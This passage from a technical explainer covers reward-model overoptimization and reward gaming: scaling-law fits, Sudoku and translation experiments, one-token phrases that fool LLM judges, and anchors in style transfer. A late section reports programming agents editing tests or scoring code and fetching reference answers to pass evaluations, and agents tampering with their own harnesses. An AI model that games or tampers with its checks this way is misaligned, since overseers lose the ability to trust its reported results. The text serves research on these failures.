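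The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a policy against one of the small models, the proxy, and recorded the scores from both models throughout. They shifted the scores so the starting policy averaged zero, and measured the gold reward in standard deviations.

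One of their examples shows best-of-$n$ sampling on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| $n$ | Answer with the highest proxy reward | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled to look for fossils | 0.90 | 0.27 |
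| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples the proxy picks the right answer, but with a hundred it picks a nonsensical one to which it gives a much higher score. The proxy reward never falls as $n$ grows, because adding samples cannot lower the maximum. The gold reward fluctuates on a single question, but its average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

### Where the curves peak

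Gao and colleagues plot the gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence,

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)}.$$

The square root is convenient because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. In their reinforcement learning runs it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of samples:

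$$D_{\text{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

A thousand samples give 5.9 nats and 60,000 give only 10.0.

The researchers tried various formulas and settled on one for each method of optimization:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

Here $R$ is the average gold reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are coefficients that they fit separately for each method and reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. In both formulas, $\alpha$ determines the initial gain and $\beta$ determines how quickly the gain wears off.

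Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another coefficient.

Setting the derivative of each curve to zero gives its peak.

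| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at distance $d$ | $\alpha-2\beta d$ | $\alpha-\beta-\beta\ln d$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\dfrac{\alpha}{2\beta}$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\dfrac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\dfrac{\alpha}{\beta}$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(One caption in the paper labels $\alpha/2\beta$ as the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

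Round numbers, chosen only for illustration, show how the two methods differ. For best-of-$n$, let $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.15$. The gold reward peaks at $d=2$, which is 4 nats or about 147 samples, where it is 0.60 standard deviations above its starting value. The gain disappears at $d=4$, or 16 nats, but reaching that point would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so the inefficiency of best-of-$n$ sampling partly protects it from overoptimization.

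Reinforcement learning has no such protection. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gold reward peaks at 0.90 when $d=e^{1.5}\approx4.5$, or about 20 nats. It falls back to its starting value at 148 nats, and at 250 nats it is 0.82 below that value. A training run that continues will pass through all of these distances, and the proxy reward may well rise throughout.

The measured curves have the same general pattern. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$, both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods, because a policy can change in ways that increase it without affecting either reward. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the methods looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

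Random error in the proxy can explain part of the gap between the two rewards. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both have normal distributions. When a program selects for a high proxy reward, the expected share of the gain that is real is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, half of the apparent improvement is real. The gold reward would then keep rising with the proxy reward, so noise of this kind would never make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to errors on text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep favoring length well past the point where it helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized policies write very long answers to questions that called for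 short ones.

### Larger reward models and more data

Optimizing against a larger proxy reward model is safer. Gao and colleagues held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the reward model. Both coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size for best-of-$n$. For reinforcement learning, one value of $\alpha$ fitted every size, and only $\beta$ changed, falling as the reward model grew.

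Because $\beta$ appears in an exponent in the reinforcement learning formula, small changes in it have large effects. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ by a tenth, from 0.20 to 0.18, moves the peak from 20 nats to 35 and raises its height by 19%. This sensitivity makes the formula a risky guide to when to stop training, since a small error in estimating $\beta$ causes a large error in the location of the peak.

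More preference data also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients didn't follow as clean a trend. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but four passes over the same comparisons were no better than one. There was weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons are equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data.

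A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. The larger policy evidently wasn't better at exploiting the proxy, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

### What a synthetic gold reward leaves out

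With a synthetic gold reward, researchers can score any number of outputs against a fixed standard, however far the policy has moved from the initial model. They can then measure how a proxy departs from the source of its labels, and how this depends on the proxy's size, its training data and the optimization method. The human judgments that Stiennon and colleagues collected show a similar rise and fall, so the general shape is unlikely to be an artefact of using a model as the judge.

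The experiment can't show whether the labels themselves capture what people want. In the riddle example, the gold model gives the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so it ranks the wrong answer higher. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as their main limitation, because a mismatch between labels and human intent is a second source of overoptimization that their experiment leaves out.

Ziegler and colleagues had already encountered that second source with human raters. They used 60,000 human comparisons to train policies to summarize text, and the policies learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of the sentences in the Reddit summaries and 98% in the summaries of news articles. Raters still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers suspected that some raters were checking for copied text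 as a quick way to confirm accuracy. Scores from a gold reward model trained on those ratings would probably have risen steadily as the policies trained.

The gold model and its proxies were all GPT-3 models with an added output for the score, so they may share blind spots. If the gold model and a proxy both overrate the same bad answer, that answer counts as a success in the experiment, which would make overoptimization look milder than it is. The gold model may also be unreliable on the strange text that a policy produces once training has moved it far from its starting point, and that error could go in either direction.

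Gao and colleagues considered their 2022 models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for systems that could. The comparisons, such as the advantage of a larger reward model, are safer to apply to other settings than the particular distances, which were measured with one set of models and training settings.

### How much drift the preference data can support

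Later work has extended the pattern beyond separate reward models. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons. The relation between data and safe distance stayed unclear until September 2026, when Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a formula for it. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

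$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence that the policy may use.

The theory treats the task as choosing a response from a large pool. The responses' gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and only a fraction $p$ of the pool suits any given prompt. Under these assumptions, the gain has two upper limits.

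The first ceiling comes from the KL divergence. For every positive number $t$, the expected gain $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This minimum is linear in $\sqrt{K}$, which is the distance $d$ used in the 2022 paper, so it agrees with the roughly linear initial rise in the best-of-$n$ curve.

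The second ceiling comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons can mention at most $2M$ responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of them suit a new prompt. The data says nothing about the rest of the pool, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those, which gives a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$. Putting the two together,

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

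Beyond the point where the ceilings meet, more KL divergence can't raise the bound. If $p$ is 0.01 and there are 50,000 comparisons, that point is at 6.9 nats, and doubling the data moves it to 7.6. Each doubling adds at most 0.69 nats, so on this account collecting more preferences is a slow way to make room for more optimization.

The theory explains why gains run out, but not why quality then falls. The proof that the bound is nearly achievable uses a proxy equal to the exact expected gold reward given the data, and optimizing such a proxy never lowers the expected gold reward. Real reward models account for uncertainty less accurately, so optimizing them can lower it.

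Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on much newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3 supplied the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Using different model families reduces the worry that the gold and proxy models share blind spots. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then applied best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any $n$.

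For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, they fitted four possible relations between this peak and the amount of data.

| Peak gold reward grows with | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\log M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\log M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

The results clearly favor slow, logarithmic growth, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. A statistical test favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ for both larger proxies with noise-free labels, but couldn't distinguish the two for the smallest proxy. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the best fits dropped to around 0.95 or 0.96, and plain $\log M$ fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of more comparisons from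 that of more varied prompts.

The researchers fitted the height of the peak but not its location, so the advice about how far a policy can safely move rests on the theory. They also reweighted the sampled responses to approximate the policy that ideal training with a KL penalty would produce, rather than training a policy with reinforcement learning, and obtained nearly the same fits.

Reinforcement learning may not follow the rule so neatly in practice. The summarization dataset from 2020 contained 64,832 comparisons, for which the second ceiling is at most 11.8 nats even if every response suits every prompt. The policies that Stiennon and colleagues recommended had KL divergences of 14 and 18 nats, and people liked their summaries. This is consistent with the theory, since some of the KL divergence in reinforcement learning can come from changes that don't affect the reward. But an engineer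 who stopped training at the theoretical limit might stop too early.

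## Why both scoring models fail, and where the likeness ends

The generator that put "great" in front of a review and the policy that wrote gibberish both received scores that were too high for their text. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three reasons a scoring model can give such scores. People may have mislabelled some of its training examples. The labels may be right, but a feature unrelated to quality may happen to accompany the good examples. Or the training data may contain nothing like the text the model has to score.

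They use the term reward gaming for what happens when outputs with some undesirable pattern earn high rewards and become common as training goes on. To study each cause separately, they turned Sudoku into a text-generation task. A valid Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid in which every row, column and three-by-three block contains the numbers 1 to 9 once each. The researchers wrote each grid as a sequence of 81 numbers, gave a small generator the first 36 to 80 of them, and trained it to write the rest. The reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the finished grid was valid. Because a simple program can check any grid, the researchers also knew the true quality of each output.

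### Five hundred wrong labels in a million

To test the effect of wrong labels, the researchers trained the classifier on a million grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. Five hundred of the "valid" grids broke the rules, so 0.05% of all labels were wrong. All 500 ended in 7, and no other grid did. This pattern imitates annotators who always misjudge one kind of example. The classifier labelled 99.3% of held-out grids correctly, but it accepted every one of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7.

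A generator that only imitated the grids labelled valid solved 74.7% of the puzzles. After reinforcement learning against the classifier, fewer than 15% of the grids were valid, although the average reward rose above 0.8, which should mean that more than 80% were. About 85% of the grids ended in 7.

The generator began by imitating grids of which one in a thousand ended in 7, so it would have written such a grid now and then. Training probably favored these grids because they always passed, while a real attempt at the puzzle failed about a quarter of the time. Writing a 7 at the end is also much easier to learn than solving Sudoku.

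### Correct labels and misleading patterns

In another version of the experiment, the classifier was trained on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones, all correctly labeled. Nine random digits are all different only about one time in a thousand, so nearly every invalid grid had a repeat among its last nine digits. Checking those digits for a repeat was enough to tell the two groups apart, and the classifier reached 99.9% accuracy on held-out grids.

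In the first 1,500 training steps, the generator wrote about 133,000 grids without such a repeat, but 92.8% of them were invalid because they broke the rules elsewhere. The invalid grids had an average reward of 0.983 and the valid ones 0.999, so solving the puzzle properly added almost nothing to the reward.

Pang and colleagues found the same problem in real data. Experts had marked the errors in a collection of Chinese-to-English translations, and the researchers trained a model to predict, word by word, which parts were free of errors. They then used its predictions as the reward for a translation system. The experts had found no fault with 98.3% of the ellipses ("..."), presumably because an ellipsis is hard to get wrong. Late in training, more than three quarters of the sampled translations contained one. The system's BLEU score was 23.1 before reinforcement learning and never exceeded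 21.0 after it.

In a different run, the model overused the word "conduct", which made up only 0.01% of the words in the data but was free of errors about 95% of the time. It rewrote a sentence about countries reporting evidence of the Zika virus to say that they had "been able to conduct the evidence". In another run, the model overused "in accordance with". The researchers suspect that if they banned one such phrase, training would produce another, perhaps one harder to recognize.

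A more recent case, in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), looks similar. The reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy kept apologizing, and training collapsed.

### Text unlike the training data

In the experiment on the third cause, every grid in the classifier's training data, valid or invalid, ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted only 1 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 1, but it accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids that ended in another number, a case its training had not covered. After reinforcement learning, the reward was again above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of the generated grids were valid.

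In one real example, a summarizer had to write one summary faithful to each of several articles. Its reward came from a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to an article, with 79% accuracy. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data was 7 tokens long, but after training, more than 90% of the summarizer's outputs had 2 tokens or fewer. The classifier judged only whether a summary was faithful, not whether it was informative. A summary with almost no content can hardly contradict an article, so the classifier may have been right to judge these summaries faithful.

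Failures on long translations were harder to see. BLEURT is a model trained on human ratings to score translations. Only 58 of the 247,157 translations in its training data were highly repetitive, with more than 40% of their three-word sequences repeated, and very long translations were even rarer. Pang and colleagues used BLEURT as the reward for German-to-English translation. On the longest inputs, highly repetitive translations scored 42.7 on average, while those with less than 20% repetition scored 42.3. Repetition increased during training, even with a large KL coefficient. Yet the average BLEURT score over the whole test set rose from 63.9 to 65.5, so training appeared to succeed.

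In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a language model that failed in the same way as the summarizer. They trained this policy on reasoning questions, with a 72-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The judge compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and many were bare openings such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted them anyway. In a separate test, it accepted the phrase "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 67% of the questions in one benchmark.

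The repair supports the view that a gap in the training data caused the failure. Two judges were built from the same 7-billion-parameter model. One, trained on 160,000 graded answers, accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time on a benchmark of general reasoning questions. The other, trained on the same answers plus 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong, accepted it 2.0% of the time.

As Pang and colleagues acknowledge, their 2022 experiments show that each cause can lead to gaming, but not how often it does. For the Sudoku experiments, they also chose the KL coefficient that gave the highest classifier reward, a choice that favors gaming.

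### Why high test accuracy gives little protection

Test accuracy is an average over examples that resemble the training data. In the experiment with wrong labels, the 50,000 test grids should have included about 25 mislabelled ones. These had the same wrong label as their counterparts in training, so the classifier's mistake counted as correct. Even with corrected labels, the mistake would have lowered accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points.

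An optimizer doesn't sample inputs in those proportions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from a known result about training with a KL penalty. The ideal policy $\pi_r$ is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the reference policy's responses contain a pattern that raises the reward by $\Delta$ without improving quality, and that the rewards are otherwise equal. After ideal training, the fraction becomes

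$$\varepsilon'=\frac{\varepsilon\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.0005$, $\Delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the share of responses with the pattern rises from 0.05% to 92%. A test on the reference policy's outputs could easily miss the pattern.

The same exponential makes some errors far more harmful than others, although ordinary accuracy gives them all the same weight. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is again 0.1, the top tenth of responses by reward receives 63% of the trained policy's probability, and the lowest tenth receives less than 0.01%. A reward model can therefore misjudge bad responses with little effect, while errors near the top ruin the policy. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reward model which ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly brings the policy close to the best achievable result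 at moderate KL divergence.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold reward, with the others as proxies, and they measured how much of the possible gain in gold reward they achieved by optimizing against a proxy. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ sampling and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy still led to policies of quite different quality. For PPO, accuracy at telling very good responses from middling ones was the better predictor, as the theory would suggest.

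Two papers from autumn 2026 report the same problem with other kinds of scorer. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies robots trained against a visual reward model, found that the reward model was accurate on average but performed poorly on the cases that optimization made more common. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models against an automatic checker that sometimes accepted wrong answers. The share of answers that passed rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The runs were small, with 320 sampled responses each, and more than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, but the pass rate rose and correctness fell in all five repetitions.

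### Sorting the style-transfer cases

The three causes account for most of what went wrong in style transfer, though not equally well.

| Case | Closest cause | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| "Game" and "phone" in Amazon reviews | Misleading pattern | Good |
| Edited latent codes that flip the label but decode to the same sentence | Unlike the training data | Good |
| Strings of office vocabulary that pass a spam filter | Misleading pattern and unlike the training data | Fair |
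| "Great" at the front of a Yelp review | Unlike the training data | Poor |

The Amazon case parallels the ellipses. The ratings were presumably genuine, but different kinds of products had received different ratings. A generator can exploit a less lopsided pattern than the one for "game". Liu and colleagues counted "phone" only about three times as often in positive reviews as in negative ones, and their generator exploited that too.

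An edited latent code probably lies where the encoder never places a real sentence, so the classifier was not trained there. Office vocabulary is a real sign of legitimate email, but no one writes email made up only of it, so both causes seem to apply.

None of the known cases clearly comes from wrong labels. Yelp must contain many wrong labels, since even the wedding-dress sentence, which expresses no opinion, is labeled negative. But these errors are spread over all sorts of sentences, and a generator can exploit wrong labels only if they share a feature it can reproduce, such as the final 7.

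The Yelp trick fits worst. "Great" really is a sign of a positive review, so it isn't misleading in the way "game" is. A stray "great" at the start makes the sentence unusual, but most of it is ordinary review text. The nearest parallel is the Sudoku classifier that checked for repeats. A valid grid has none, so their absence is a real sign of validity, but the classifier treated it as sufficient.

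The content anchor also contributed, because it favored the near-copy. Pang and colleagues analyse a single reward that is too high, but a trick can get a high total from several scores without any one of them being badly wrong, and none of the three causes covers that case.

### What the scoring model reads

Liu and colleagues' style classifier takes a sentence and a style label as input, but not the source, so it can't detect that a review of a dinner has become a review of a game. Detecting that change requires a separate content score.

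A reward model takes both the prompt and the response as input, so in principle it can give a low score to text that would be fine elsewhere but doesn't answer the question. In practice, this advantage is smaller. *RRM* (2024), a paper from Google DeepMind and two universities, found that reward models have trouble separating what a particular prompt calls for from features such as length and format, which can raise the score whatever the prompt is. Adding training examples designed to remove these features' influence raised the reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 80.6% to 84.2%.

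Giving a scoring model more context can make it easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues found that their judges were much harder to fool when given only the reference answer and the response, without the question. In the summarization experiment, the faithfulness classifier read the article as well as the summary, but this didn't prevent the two-token summaries.

### Labels from a corpus and labels from raters

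The labels for style transfer usually come from an existing collection of text. A Yelp customer who gives two stars is rating a restaurant rather than individual sentences, and doesn't know that a generator will train on the review. The accidental patterns in such data come from who happened to write about what.

Preference labels come from people, so the data reflects their habits of judgment. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 of the comparisons used to train several popular reward models. When only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

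These preferences may have been justified, since a response with a list may also have been better in other ways. To isolate each feature's effect, the researchers had a language model rewrite responses to strengthen that feature while keeping the rest roughly the same. They then compared the choices of reward models with those of people on 100 pairs for each feature. The two disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs for lists, so the reward models had mostly learned a preference that people share. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Across all five features, the feature's strength correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model.

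If a reward model overrates vague answers by mistake, human evaluation will reveal the error. But if raters themselves like lists more than they should, or reward copied sentences as they did in the 2019 summarization experiment, human evaluation won't reveal the problem, because the policy's human ratings rise with its score. Style transfer could have a similar problem if the people who evaluate rewrites had such a bias. However, they are usually not the people who rated the restaurants, so the two groups' biases are at least separate, and a human check on the output has a good chance of exposing what the classifier learned by mistake.

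### How easy a trick is to spot

A style-transfer output is usually one sentence, and a reader can compare it with the source sentence. Liu and colleagues note that a person easily detects the added "great".

Responses from a language model can run to many paragraphs, and there is no source text to compare them with. Gibberish and one-word answers are still obvious, but slight overconfidence or a habit of vague phrasing is harder to notice, because any single response that shows it may be reasonable and the pattern appears only across many responses. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, observe that human evaluation can reveal a policy that has clearly deteriorated, but is expensive and easily misses small faults. Pang and colleagues call detecting obscure gaming in long texts a critical problem for future research.

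### Gradients or scores alone

In style transfer, the generator may learn from the classifier's gradients, while a policy in RLHF normally receives only scores and has to sample outputs to discover what raises them. This should make the reward model's weaknesses harder to find, particularly those in text the policy rarely writes.

Withholding gradients evidently isn't enough to protect a reward model. Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter policy, which received only scores, to find responses that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against three of the best reward models then available, the largest with 340 billion parameters. Some of the successful responses had no punctuation, and some had random text in the middle. Older attacks that make small changes to an existing text did much worse.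 In a test with a synthetic gold reward, the trained policy succeeded on every prompt, an attack that swaps in synonyms succeeded on 18.8%, and one that changes the style of the text succeeded on none.

Unlike an ordinary policy, this attacker had a second reward model to indicate where the first was probably wrong. Overtraining a policy against one reward model succeeded on only 7.6% of the same prompts. But the Sudoku generators also learned from scores alone, and they found the weakness every time.

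The two cases differ in method rather than field. Liu and colleagues combined both fields in one system, and *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) trains its generator with PPO on style scores, much as RLHF does.

### Changing the scorer instead of the text

In all of these cases, the scoring model processes the text it receives but scores it wrongly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes reward gaming, which exploits a flaw in the reward function in this way, from reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better reward model would in principle end gaming, but it would not prevent tampering, which bypasses or alters the reward model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) divides tampering into changing the reward function and corrupting the information that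 reaches it. "Reward hacking" often covers both gaming and tampering, which is why Pang and colleagues avoid the term.

Tampering requires some way to act on the scorer, and language models that work as agents often have one. An agent that writes software can run commands and edit files, and the tests that decide its score may be among those files. METR, an organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) that models from several developers had modified the tests or scoring code, or had obtained an existing answer that the scorer used to check their work, in its evaluations of programming and AI research skills. Obtaining the answer leaves the scorer intact, so it isn't tampering in the strict sense, but it also depends on access to more than the text of a response.

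The benchmark *EvilGenie* (2025) tested commercial programming agents for reward hacking and found explicit cases in OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. One of its three detection methods checks whether the agent has edited the test files, which is unnecessary in style transfer because the model can't edit the classifier that scores it.

A style-transfer generator has no equivalent means, because it can only write sentences. The training program passes each sentence to the classifier and reads the score, and no sentence can change the classifier's code or overwrite that score. The closest thing to an exception is a classifier that continues to train on the generator's outputs, as in the repaired Amazon system, because those outputs do alter the classifier. But the researchers built that channel, and it trains the classifier to reject what the generator writes. The generator also receives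 no reward for its effect on later versions of the classifier.

The same holds for a language model that only writes responses for a reward model to read. The comparison is therefore limited to systems that only write text, whereas RLHF can also involve systems that act on their surroundings. Agents that modify their own software are even less like style transfer models. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent keeps its changes from one round to the next, so a corrupted evaluation can persist and compound. A better way of scoring the text can't fix this, because the agent may have changed the program that computes the score.

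## Anchoring the output to the source text

Style transfer systems use content anchors to keep the generator from discarding the source. Researchers have built these anchors in several ways, and each misses some kinds of lost content.

### Reconstruction and cycle consistency

Let $s$ be the style of the source sentence $x$, let $s'$ be the target style, and let $\pi_\theta(y\mid x,s')$ be the probability that the generator writes $y$ when asked to put $x$ into style $s'$. Reconstruction is the simplest anchor and involves no rewriting. The training program gives the generator a sentence together with the style it already has, and trains it to return the same sentence:

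$$L_{\text{rec}}=-\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\pi_\theta(x\mid x,s)\right].$$

This teaches the generator to produce readable sentences from its input. But the loss doesn't depend on any rewritten sentence, so it can't penalize rewrites that drop content.

Cycle consistency tests the rewrite by a round trip. The generator first rewrites $x$ in the target style, giving $\hat{y}$. It then receives $\hat{y}$ with the original style, and the loss is high if it gives the original sentence a low probability:

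$$L_{\text{cyc}}=-\mathbb{E}_x\left[\log\pi_\theta(x\mid\hat{y},s)\right].$$

In *Style Transformer*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2019) trained a system on Yelp reviews with both losses and a style term, then removed each in turn.

| Training terms | Accuracy (%) | BLEU with human rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 93.6 | 17.1 |
| Without reconstruction | 50.0 | 0 |
| Without cycle consistency | 94.2 | 8.6 |
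| Without the style term | 3.3 | 22.9 |

Without the reconstruction loss, the generator wrote a single word whatever the input. Without the cycle loss, it changed the style slightly more often but lost much more of the content. Without the style term, it copied its input, which is the easiest way to make the reconstruction and cycle losses small.

A low cycle loss shows that the generator can recover the source from the rewrite, but not that a reader would find the same content there. The generator can undo a "great" added to the front of a sentence just by deleting the first word. Even "beef bolognese in the game" probably leaves enough context to guess that "game" replaced "oven". Information about the source can also leak through in this system, because the second pass reads the generator's word probabilities instead of the chosen words. Those probabilities can carry traces of the source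 that no longer appear in the finished sentence.

Liu and colleagues likewise warn that the cycle loss may correlate only weakly with content preservation. They use it to start training, then switch to comparing the output directly with the source text.

### BLEU and embedding similarity

The most literal comparison is BLEU between the source and the output, with the loss

$$L_{\text{BLEU}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\mathrm{BLEU}(y,x)\right].$$

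BLEU counts matching word sequences, so it doesn't measure how much a changed word matters. Replacing "oven" with "game" lowers the score by the same amount as replacing it with "stove".

Embedding similarity, the cosine between two sentence vectors, penalizes new wording less. Liu and colleagues took their version from *Beyond BLEU* (Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2019), which used it to reward machine translations for matching a human translation. In that paper, a German-to-English system trained on similarity scored 28.56 BLEU, compared with 27.92 for one trained on BLEU itself.

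The vector for a sentence is the average of the vectors for its word pieces. Averages ignore order, so "the waiter ignored my wife" and "my wife ignored the waiter" have a similarity of 1. They also ignore repetition, because a sentence written twice has the same average as the sentence written once. Wieting and colleagues ran into this second weakness in their first experiments, where nothing stopped the model from writing long sentences that repeated words. A penalty on long outputs alone then favored short ones. They settled on a penalty for any difference in length, which gives the loss

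$$L_{\text{sim}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{LP}(x,y)^{1/4}\,\mathrm{sim}(x,y)\right],\qquad \mathrm{LP}(x,y)=\exp\left(1-\frac{\max(|x|,|y|)}{\min(|x|,|y|)}\right),$$

where $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the lengths of the two texts. (In translation, the human reference takes the place of $x$.) An output twice as long as the source has its similarity multiplied by 0.78.

Liu and colleagues print this penalty with the fraction upside down. In that form, doubling the length would multiply the similarity by 1.13, so the term would reward the change in length it is supposed to prevent. Since they say they use the whole measure from the translation paper, the error is probably in the printed formula, not in their code.

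Even the correct penalty does little to discourage small additions, since adding one word to the front of a twelve-word sentence lowers the reward by about 2%. It also didn't eliminate repetition in translation. Human raters preferred the similarity-trained systems for three source languages but not for Turkish, where repeated words remained a significant problem.

### How an anchor can encourage gaming

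To compare the two direct anchors, Liu and colleagues trained one system with BLEU as its content reward and another with embedding similarity. The BLEU system more often put a strongly positive word at the start of an otherwise intact sentence, while the similarity system tended to edit inside the sentence.

One of their examples isolates the reason, because both systems changed exactly one word. The source was "just a frozen patty cooked like a home one." The BLEU system replaced "just" with "great", making the sentence ungrammatical, while the similarity system replaced "frozen" with "great" and produced a real compliment. The source has ten words, counting the full stop, and BLEU compares the outputs with it as follows.

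| Sequences that still match the source | "Just" replaced | "Frozen" replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Two words | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Three words | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Four words | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| BLEU (geometric mean × 100) | 88.0 | 70.7 |

BLEU measures how many word sequences the output shares with the source. The first or last word of a sentence belongs to only one sequence of each length, so changing it removes fewer matches than changing a word further in, which belongs to several. Training a generator on BLEU therefore penalizes edits least at the edges of the sentence, regardless of where the sentiment is expressed.

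The similarity scores for these two outputs were 94.6 and 88.5, so the worse one also scored higher on the embedding anchor, but by 6 points instead of 17. Word order can't explain that gap, since it doesn't affect the average. The gap probably arises because "frozen" is more informative about the patty than "just" is.

In a second pair, a proper rewrite needs a larger change. The source says that Wendy's has been known to be cheap with its drink refills for years. The BLEU system only added "great" to the front, and scored 93.0 on BLEU and 97.5 on similarity. The similarity system wrote that Wendy's "has been great with their drink refills for years", which scored 57.2 and 84.9. Much of its low BLEU score comes from BLEU's penalty for short outputs, since this rewrite is three words shorter than the source.

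The averages on Yelp show what the choice of anchor cost:

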